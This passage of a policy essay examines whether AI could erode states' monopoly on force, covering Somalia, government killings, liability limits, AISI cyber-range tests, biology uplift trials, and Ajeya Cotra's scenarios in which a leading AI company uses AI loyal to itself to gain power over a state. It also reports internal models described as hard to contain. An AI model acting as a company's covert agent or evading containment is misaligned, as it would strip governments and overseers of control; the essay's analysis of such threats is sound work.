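Somalia is the usual test of what happens without a state. It had no working central government for many years after rebels overthrew the dictator Siad Barre in January 1991. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared eighteen measures of welfare in the last years of Barre's rule and in 2000 to 2005. Fourteen had improved, including life expectancy, which rose from 46 years to about 48, and infant mortality, which fell from 152 to 115 deaths per 1,000 births. Literacy and school enrolment fell.

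The comparison leaves out the civil war and famine of the early 1990s, which killed more than 200,000 people by common estimates. It also measures anarchy against an exceptionally bad government that had killed tens of thousands of its own citizens, and Leeson doesn't claim that Somalis were better off than they would have been under a decent state. Later events fit Nozick's account fairly well. In 2006 a union of Islamic courts, backed by Mogadishu businessmen who were tired of paying off warlords, defeated them and became the dominant force in the capital. The Ethiopian army drove the union out before the end of the year, and Somalia had no national army to resist foreign invasion, the danger Smith put first.

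Homicide rates mostly leave out people killed by governments. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times as many as died in battle. He later raised the figure to 262 million. With an average world population of roughly 2.7 billion, his lower total comes to about 70 deaths per 100,000 people per year, which is higher than Europe's average homicide rate in the fifteenth century. Many historians think his numbers are too high, especially for the Soviet Union, but even half that rate would be close to the fifteenth-century average.

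A few regimes did most of this killing, and Rummel found that democracies killed far fewer of their own people. He concluded that governments should be limited rather than abolished. His count is strong evidence for Locke's complaint about absolute rulers. It also means that a policy that strengthens the state against private violence has to account for the risk from the state itself, particularly if AI makes repression easier.

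### Why lawsuits and insurance fail for catastrophes

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company much less when the harm it might cause exceeds what it could pay in damages. This is a problem for leaving AI to the ordinary law of damages, which even people who accept a strong state may want to do.

A product with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm imposes an expected loss of $10 billion on society. If the firm that makes it is worth $1 trillion, a court can take no more than that, so the firm's own expected loss is only $1 billion. If a $3 billion precaution would remove the risk, paying for it would leave society $7 billion better off on balance but the firm $2 billion worse off, so the firm would have no financial reason to pay. The problem is worse for small firms, since a start-up worth $100 million would have an expected loss of only $100,000 from the same risk.

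A law requiring full insurance would help if anyone could supply it, but insurers can also lose no more than they own. The capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, is a small fraction of $10 trillion. Insurers also have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. The US Congress has dealt with similar gaps in insurance before. In 1957 it capped the liability of nuclear operators because private insurers would not cover a very large accident, and in 2002 it agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism after many had stopped offering cover.

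Courts could close part of the gap. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that they add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money, but this works only if a small accident happens before a catastrophe.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said in an interview that Wiblin published that government is best placed to deal with catastrophic risks. He added that one can reasonably doubt whether markets, insurance and liability will handle very unlikely disasters efficiently. He has little reason to exaggerate this point, since he opposes most proposals to regulate AI and values lawsuits as a flexible response to harms that nobody predicted.

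### Whether protection is a legal duty

American courts generally can't make a government protect anyone. In 1984 a Wisconsin man beat his four-year-old son, Joshua DeShaney, so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had received repeated reports of abuse but had left him at home. Joshua and his mother sued under the constitutional rule that no state may deprive a person of life or liberty without due process. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected their claim 6–3. The majority held that the rule stops the state from harming people but doesn't oblige it to protect them from one another, unless it has taken them into custody. The majority also said that the county had not helped create the danger, and some lower courts have since let victims sue when officials did create it.

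The European Court of Human Rights took a different view in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 shot and wounded him and killed his father. The police had known about the teacher's behaviour for months. The court held that the right to life can oblige a state to protect people from private violence. The duty arises when the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of identified people. They must then take reasonable steps within their powers, but the duty must not place an impossible burden on the police. The Osmans lost on this point because they couldn't show that the police ought to have recognised such a risk.

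In *Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017), the same court extended the duty to people who could not be identified in advance. More than 330 people died after gunmen seized a school in Beslan in 2004. The authorities had been warned days earlier of an attack on a school in the area, and the court found that they had done too little to prevent it.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe at some unknown date would probably not count as an immediate risk under the European test, and American constitutional law imposes no general duty to protect people even from risks that are certain. Premise 1 is therefore mainly a moral and political claim, and if anyone enforces it, voters do. *DeShaney* still left legislatures free to protect people in any way the constitution allows.

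### The dispute about acting early

Ball and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, disagree about when a government should use that power, but they mostly agree on how capable AI will become. Ball put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 per cent, but he thinks government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive" and that early rules tend to lock in mistakes.

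Ball gives the example of open-weight models, which might save the public from a few overpowerful companies or might prove a terrible idea. A law passed now could settle the question before anybody knows the answer. He makes a similar point about AI that learns new skills on the job. If developers achieve this by giving models a much longer working memory, the rules hardly need to change, but if models update their own parameters as they work, the risks are quite different. Ball also expects interest groups to capture any new regulator. A board set up to prevent catastrophes would soon face pressure from teachers, therapists and others who wanted it to protect their jobs. He will bet his own money on his forecasts, but he thinks 60 or 70 per cent confidence is too little for rules that bind millions of people.

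Ball makes an exception for quantum computers. Researchers have very good mathematical reasons to expect that a powerful one could break the encryption now in wide use. The damage would be enormous, and the known remedy is new encryption that a quantum computer can't break. The US government has therefore set standards for such encryption before the threat has arrived, and Apple already uses it in its messaging service. Ball thinks parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity are similar, if less clearly defined.

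Wiblin replies that a government which waits until the danger is plain may act too late, because it needs time to write rules and build institutions. If it starts early, it can see how the rules work and improve them each year. Waiting also won't bring a moment when everything is clear, since the technology keeps changing. He compares Ball to a doctor who recommends one treatment to patients but would choose another for himself. Patients would usually want his advice to reflect everything he believes, including his hunches. Ball answers that acting on hunches about AI would do more harm than good on average, because so many of them will be wrong.

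Each can find support in Ball's record. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and in 2025 he supported its milder successor, SB 53. He points out that no catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented occurred in between. This is weak evidence, because a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance almost never happens, whether or not anyone guards against it. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out about a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, changed his mind. California then took another year to pass SB 53.

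The disagreement therefore depends largely on how long before the harm a clear warning will come and how long the government needs to respond. If a law takes one year, Ball's advice is sound with three years' warning but fails with three months', however wise the eventual law. Encryption is a good case for acting early partly because replacing it takes many years, and because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a machine that can decrypt them.

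Calling protection a core function doesn't settle how likely a harm must be before the government acts. Suppose a rule would cost the economy $1 billion and would prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe. On expected cost alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. A government that gives protection priority might count harm from violence ten times as heavily as other losses, and would then act if the chance were above 1 in 100,000. It would still have a threshold and need an estimate of the risk to compare with it. Only absolute priority would remove the threshold, and then any danger, however remote, would justify any cost, which is the slippery slope Rothbard feared.

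## Individuals and small groups with the means of mass harm

A government that sets a threshold for acting early needs to estimate the risk. For attacks by private individuals, the estimate depends on how many people want to cause mass harm and how many of them could do it.

### Motive and ability

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that individuals have rarely killed on a huge scale because doing so takes both motive and ability, and few people have both. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable temperament and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill as many people as possible usually lacks the training and discipline. Amodei fears that AI could make up for that lack. He imagines a model guiding an average person through a technical process over weeks or months and correcting mistakes, much as technical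 support helps someone fix a computer.

Amodei takes this worry from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Amodei also names some people who had both motive and ability. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs for nearly twenty years before the FBI caught him. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Aum is also evidence of how hard such attacks are, because it had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons killed nobody.

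Amodei thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that people who could carry out such an attack might not choose to. A disease could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. Months of careful work may also be more than most disturbed people can stand, even with help. He replies that this is flimsy protection, since terrorists with a cause can be very patient, as the 11 September hijackers were, and the motive has to arise only once. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of users.

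*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes AI as unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. This fits Amodei's argument, which does not depend on more people wanting to do harm.

### Wittes, Blum and Bostrom

Benjamin Wittes, a writer on national security law, and Gabriella Blum, a Harvard law professor, made a similar case in *The Future of Violence* (2015). They argued that computer networks, biotechnology and cheap robots let individuals attack strangers from anywhere, and expose everyone to such attacks. One of their examples is Luis Mijangos, who secretly took over more than a hundred computers from his home in California. About 230 people used those computers, and he blackmailed women and girls with what he found.

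Wittes and Blum conclude that governments will need strong powers to keep people safe, and will have to share the work with the companies that own the networks and laboratories. They also point out that an attacker may live abroad, out of reach of even a state that has perfect control of force at home. The attackers they describe still needed skill; Mijangos, for example, knew a lot about computers. Amodei adds that an attacker might be able to rent that skill.

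The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and some grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

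- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when states' vital interests are at stake.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that physicists had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need materials that only states have managed to produce, but nobody could have been sure of that before doing the physics. In this scenario, governments could hardly ban glass and batteries, and every large country would contain a few people willing to use the method. Cities might become uninhabitable, even though the army would still be much stronger than any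 of the attackers.

Bostrom considers four remedies: slowing or redirecting technology, changing people's motives, far better preventive policing, and far better global governance. He doubts that the first two could be complete enough. He therefore takes preventive policing seriously as a remedy for easily made nuclear weapons, and describes an extreme version. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that if monitoring one person cost $140 a year, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He presents the system as a thought experiment and admits that it could serve a tyrant. Rummel's estimate of how many people governments have killed is a strong reason to take that risk seriously.

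### A simple model of the risk

The argument about motive and ability comes down to a multiplication:

expected attacks = people with access × share with intent × chance of success

Suppose that a billion people use AI and that 100 of them, or one in ten million, intend mass harm. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.0001. If AI raises that chance to one in a hundred, the expected number is 1. The probability that at least one attack succeeds is then about 63 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent.

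Amodei's point about experts also fits the model. Suppose that 100,000 people already have the relevant training and are as likely as anyone else to intend harm, and that each person who intends harm has a one-in-ten chance of success.

| Group | People | Share with intent | Chance of success | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public, no AI help | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 |
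| Experts, no AI help | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 0.001 |
| General public, strong AI help | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 |

Without AI, the experts are ten times as dangerous as everyone else combined, so it makes sense to concentrate on laboratories and their staff. With strong AI help, nearly all the danger comes from the general public, so vetting laboratory staff would barely reduce it.

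These numbers are invented, except for the rough number of users. Nobody knows what share of people would attempt mass murder if it became easy. Past attacks are little guide, because the attackers were willing to try when it was hard. The chance of success is also unknown and depends on defences that will change. If the true share with intent is between one in a hundred million and one in a million, and the chance of success is between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred, the expected number of attacks could be anywhere from 0.001 to 10. A government could reasonably ignore the low figure, but the high one would be an emergency.

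The surveillance Bostrom describes would flag mostly innocent people, even under favourable assumptions. If AI monitors wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, they would flag about 10,000 of the billion users. If they also caught all 100 users who intended mass harm, 99 per cent of the suspects would still be innocent.

### Tests of AI hacking

Researchers can at least measure part of the chance of success, most clearly for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten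 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

By December AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to build with help from the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately weak path for the model to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)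 describes a rapid advance since April.

AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that helped the models. Automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI responded to its alarms. The machines lacked the latest security updates, and one of their stronger protections didn't work inside the simulation. A mistake in the network's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, the network had none of the careless staff or forgotten old machines found in real companies.

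Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63 per cent on easy challenges and 39 per cent on hard ones, but the model solved none in the top category, "Elite". The best-protected systems therefore seem to have been out of reach for the model, at least in this test.

The low price may matter more than the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so $100,000 would pay for about 600 attempts of that length. Even if each attempt on a real company had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who didn't care which company he hit would almost certainly get into at least one. But breaking into a company is very different from killing thousands of people, and Amodei thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill than biological attacks.

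### Trials of AI help in biology

Two good recent trials in biology compared novices who could use AI with novices who had the internet but no AI, and their results support different conclusions.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, and the paper's main estimate is a 4.16-fold improvement. On three of the four problem sets that experts had also tried, the novices with AI beat the experts, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Almost 90 per cent of participants said that the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

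*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus, though no one worked with a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to work with AI and 76 to work without it, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in. Four participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

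This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished in either group. The results are also consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate. People with AI tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

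The difference between the two trials supports the reply that practical skill limits attackers more than knowledge does. A novice can get a correct answer from a model and still ruin the experiment. Hong and colleagues also gave every participant a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Governments can make that harder, but Amodei notes that no US federal rule requires companies that make custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. In an MIT study, 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that such a check should have caught.

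Both trials, however, used AI models from 2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. In the model above, tripling that chance would raise expected attacks from 0.0001 to 0.0003, but reaching one expected attack would require a ten-thousandfold increase. The published trials show no increase like that, but they can't rule one out for later models, especially if those models can direct laboratory equipment and the attacker no longer needs manual skill.

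### The offence-defence balance

The people attackers threaten can use AI too. Whether AI makes them safer overall depends on the offence-defence balance, the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending.

In software, defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code before attackers do, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large suppliers repair hundreds of flaws in one update, and the developers of Linux, the system that runs much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC head still expects a large increase in attacks, because many organisations have tolerated known weaknesses for years.

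*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record patching in September but no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September. The attackers used cheap open models with tools that security testers had developed, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. So far, AI-driven attacks have mostly harmed organisations that neglected basic security.

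David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, gives a reason to expect attackers to keep some advantage. An attacking program gets clear feedback because a break-in either works or it doesn't, and a failed attempt has few consequences. A defender rarely knows whether a precaution has worked. A hasty repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to consider each step and answer for it. Attackers can therefore hand over more of their work to AI than defenders can. Chismon is describing today's defensive systems, which he thinks research could improve.

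The balance looks worse for defenders in biology. Amodei points out that a disease spreads by itself, while governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for millions of people. They have no equivalent of a software update that reaches most of the population overnight. He supports better vaccines, air purification and early detection, but until they improve he would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

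Open-weight models help both defenders and attackers. A hospital can use one to check its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and no supplier can cut it off. An attacker can use the same model, remove its safeguards and work without anyone watching. AISI found that leading open models in 2026 were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stays at its 2026 level, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, will be freely available between March and June 2027. But AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

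The delay is valuable if defenders use it. They can find and fix flaws with the best closed models before open models let everyone else find them. A four-month head start doesn't help an organisation that takes a year to install updates. A similar delay in biology would help only if governments used it to work on vaccines, detection and other defences. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a biological model's training data. AISI found that this works, though further training by someone else may undo it.

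### Noah Smith's comparison with weapons

Noah Smith thinks Amodei understates the danger by writing mainly about models that give advice. Smith argues in Noahpinion that AI agents can also carry out attacks themselves. They could crash cars, turn industrial robots against people or send soldiers false reports that they are under attack. He concludes that agents are weapons, or soon will be, and asks why governments don't regulate them like guns or tanks. His answer is that nobody has yet used one for a massacre, and that people didn't think of airliners as weapons either until 11 September 2001.

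Smith acknowledges that cars are the obvious counterexample. A driver can murder people with a car, but governments let the public drive because the economy would collapse otherwise. Agents may be just as useful, but the damage a car can do is limited. In 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Ten thousand attacks like that would kill fewer people than an engineered disease that killed a million. Usefulness can justify wide access to a dangerous machine when the worst misuse is limited, but it is a much weaker argument when the worst misuse is a pandemic. Even with cars, governments test drivers, register vehicles and set safety standards for manufacturers.

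The comparison with guns has a different problem. Lawmakers can define a gun by what it is built to do, and restricting guns doesn't stop anyone from designing a bridge or treating a patient. But an agent that repairs software has to be good at finding flaws, which is also what a hacker needs, so lawmakers would have trouble defining which agents a ban on "weapon agents" covered. Companies that run models on their own computers can refuse a particular request, which gun makers can't do. Amodei describes filters that detect and block help with biological weapons. They account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he worries that competition will tempt companies to drop them. A law requiring such filters would be much narrower than one requiring every user to have a weapons licence.

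Smith is also too strict about tanks. American federal law treats a working tank gun as a "destructive device", which a private citizen can own after registration and a background check, if the state allows it. The government can check these owners individually because there are few of them. It could do the same for a small number of people who needed a model with its safeguards removed, such as vaccine researchers or security testers, but not for a billion people using AI for everyday tasks such as email.

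The airliner example weighs against Smith's conclusion. After 2001, governments strengthened cockpit doors and searched passengers more carefully, but they didn't require passengers to hold anything like a weapons licence. The closest equivalent for AI would be to restrict a few dangerous abilities and protect the likely targets. Restricting abilities is harder with open-weight models, because nobody can add new safeguards to a copy that is already in private hands.

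### When attacks would break the monopoly

A state's monopoly on force usually survives one terrible attack, but it might not survive a wave of smaller ones, because police and intelligence services can investigate only so many at a time. Suppose a country's investigators can handle 200 serious attacks a year and solve half of them. Each attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught if there are 200 attacks, but only a 1 per cent chance if there are 10,000. Some people who had held back for fear of prison would then join in, which would reduce the chance further. A state in that position is losing its authority over force, because it can no longer punish most of the people who use force without its permission.

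Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money, already works a little like this. Many of the gangs operate from countries that won't arrest them, and victims often pay or hire private firms to help. In April 2022 a gang called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies, disrupting taxes and customs. It demanded $10 million, later raised to $20 million, and urged Costa Ricans to overthrow their government. The president declared a national emergency, but the government refused to pay and rebuilt its systems with foreign help. Conti broke up soon afterwards. Costa Rica kept its monopoly by the test that Culiacán suggests, because the attackers did not change what the government was willing to order.

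A government facing many such gangs, each using AI for most of its work, might start dropping cases for fear that the gangs would attack hospitals or the electricity supply. Citizens might begin to pay the attackers for safety, as businesses in parts of Mexico pay the cartels. The increase in attacks that Britain reported in late 2026 had led to neither outcome.

Biological attacks could end the state's monopoly on force without giving it to anyone else. Smith suggests that a hundred engineered viruses released together might bring down civilisation. If enough police, soldiers and officials died or stayed at home, nobody would enforce the law, and the attackers would not need to hold territory or make demands. Locke thought a government had dissolved when its laws were no longer enforced, though he had negligent rulers in mind.

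A state might also stop a wave of attacks but lose some independence in the process. The NCSC is developing Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to find and repair weaknesses in government networks and essential services. If only the newest models can keep up with attackers, a government that doesn't build its own will have to buy protection from the few companies that do.

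## AI companies that could rival the state

A government that buys its protection from AI companies can bargain with them as long as they compete. Ajeya Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence in June 2026 that this competition could end quite suddenly, leaving one company with more power than the government it sells to.

Cotra first argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need it for this. She expects that auditors may need it against high-speed fraud, and that police may need AI surveillance and their own drones against drones that can hunt down anyone. Eventually every army would rely on AI to defend against other armies' AI.

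For now a customer can replace one leading company's model with another's, because the companies are only a few months apart. But if AI takes over AI research and an intelligence explosion begins, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability. Perhaps no other AI system or ordinary institution could then protect people from the leader's AI. If that AI were Claude, for example, people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" for protection from Claude.

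Cotra describes two ways the leading company could use this position, both with AI that does what its owner trained it to do. The company could sell its AI to the army and police after training it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive, which she compares to having a government run by foreign double agents. The state would lose its independence, though its forces would look as strong as ever. Or the company could sell nothing and use its best AI as a vast workforce of superhuman researchers to develop weapons that threaten the US military. The state would then lose its military superiority.

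### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose a company leads its competitor by three months of progress, measured at the ordinary speed of research. The company's AI then becomes good enough to speed up its research tenfold. The competitor, still working at the ordinary speed, reaches the same point three months later and speeds up too.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Competitor's progress | Gap |
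|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The competitor is never more than three calendar months behind, but the gap between the two companies' models grows to thirty months of ordinary progress. Thirty months before December 2026, the best public models could write short programs but could not work alone for long. Anyone using one of those models to defend a network against today's models would probably lose.

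The gap might not last, so a company that wanted to use its lead against a state might have to act quickly. If the explosion produced five years of progress and the pace then returned to normal, the leader would reach that point after six months and the competitor after nine. The leader would have its full thirty-month advantage only from the third month to the sixth, and by the ninth the gap would be back to three months.

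So far the measured speed-up is much smaller than tenfold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. At that speed a three-month lead is worth six months of progress at the old pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. It also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, though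 it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Dean Ball gave 80,000 Hours several reasons to doubt that research will speed up without limit. Automated AI researchers need computing power both to run and to do experiments, and he expected it to stay scarce for at least five years. Many of the easy improvements are probably gone. He also thought it would be some time before a model could come up with a big idea and pursue it for weeks or months. That last point looks weaker than it did in 2025, since an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Scarce computing power is still a good reason to doubt a tenfold speed-up. Ball now works on frontier AI policy at OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's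 *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he has an interest in the matter that he did not have when he gave the interview.

### How close the companies are

The best public models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are about equally capable, and none of these companies has a large enough lead in public models to concern an army. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra was better at mathematics and Fable at software engineering. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched Fable 5.1, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 was tied with Astra for first place.

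Unreleased models matter most to Cotra's argument. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who said that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models are difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Nobody has published how many months ahead the internal models are, but one of them produced the Riemann proof, which suggests that the gap is large. A government that watched only the public scores could miss the beginning of the process Cotra describes.

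Companies have started to reveal a little more. In November, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, admitted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's record in December (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two companies with the same loss could therefore have very unequal models.

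### From a better model to superior force

Thirty months of progress in AI is not an army. To turn it into superior force, a company would need most of the following to be true:

- The lead lasts. Competitors don't steal the model, hire the people who built it or work out the method for themselves.
- The AI is as far ahead in weapons design, hacking and strategy as it is in AI research.
- The company can manufacture what its AI designs, or can win with software alone.
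- The government doesn't notice in time, or doesn't dare to act.
- Employees who see what is happening keep working and say nothing.

Manufacturing is probably the hardest of these to speed up. Ball disputes stories of overnight takeover because AI needs access to the physical world, where people replace equipment slowly. The United States has nuclear submarines that will stay in service until the 2050s, and he thinks connecting all the military's hardware to one system could take 15 or 20 years. He was talking about AI acting on its own and about the military's use of AI, but similar delays would hold up a company. An AI might design a new drone in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to find the motors and explosives, build the factory and test the result. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory unusually fast, in about ten months, which is still longer than the leader in the example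 above kept its advantage.

Old equipment would make one of Cotra's scenarios harder to carry out and the other easier. The leader can't use its AI to secretly control a submarine that doesn't run on it. But an army that is slow to adopt AI also defends its networks with old tools, and the leader could attack those networks with software, without building a factory. GPT-6.2 Astra has already beaten AISI's hardest simulated network, and a model thirty months ahead of it might be able to beat the defenses of real power grids and military networks.

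The company could gain leverage over the state without defeating the army, as the Sinaloa cartel did in Culiacán. It would have similar leverage if officials believed that serving a warrant on it would cause a national blackout.

### What a company lacks

A frontier AI company has no territory or soldiers, and its employees can resign. Its data centres stand at known addresses inside some state's borders. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and police could cut the supply. Nearly all the best AI chips are made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, so several governments could stop deliveries. The East India Company, by contrast, had its own troops and tax revenue thousands of miles from Parliament. The Wagner Group also had troops, but it relied on the Russian state for ammunition.

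These weaknesses matter most early on. Chips keep working for years after deliveries stop, and a company with data centres in several countries can move its work if one government cuts the power. Robots could eventually replace soldiers, although a state would have plenty of time to notice a company building a robot army.

Cutting the power also does more harm as more people rely on the company. If hospitals, banks and the army run on the company's AI, a government that switches off the data centres disables them too. This makes the double agents a more plausible threat than the private arsenal. A company whose AI runs the state's forces doesn't need its own territory, soldiers or power stations, because it can use the state's. But it has to wait until the state has handed over that much control, which could take a long time if Ball is right about the military.

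### Companies worth trillions

Ball worries about very large companies for a different reason. He says the most successful conquerors of the modern era are businesses rather than countries, because fighting is expensive and trade is profitable. He told 80,000 Hours that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us".

For comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX together were worth nearly $4 trillion in June 2026, according to Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of big tech* (2026). A $50 trillion company valued at 25 times its annual profit would earn $2 trillion a year, about twice what the United States spends on its military.

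Ball's example is South Korea, where by his rough figures some 30 families own the companies behind about 60 per cent of the economy. None of those companies could beat the South Korean army, and the courts jailed Samsung's leader, Lee Jae-yong, for bribery in 2017 and again in 2021. The president pardoned him in 2022, and the government said the economy needed him. South Korea kept its monopoly on force in all three senses, but it treated Lee more gently than it would have treated most prisoners.

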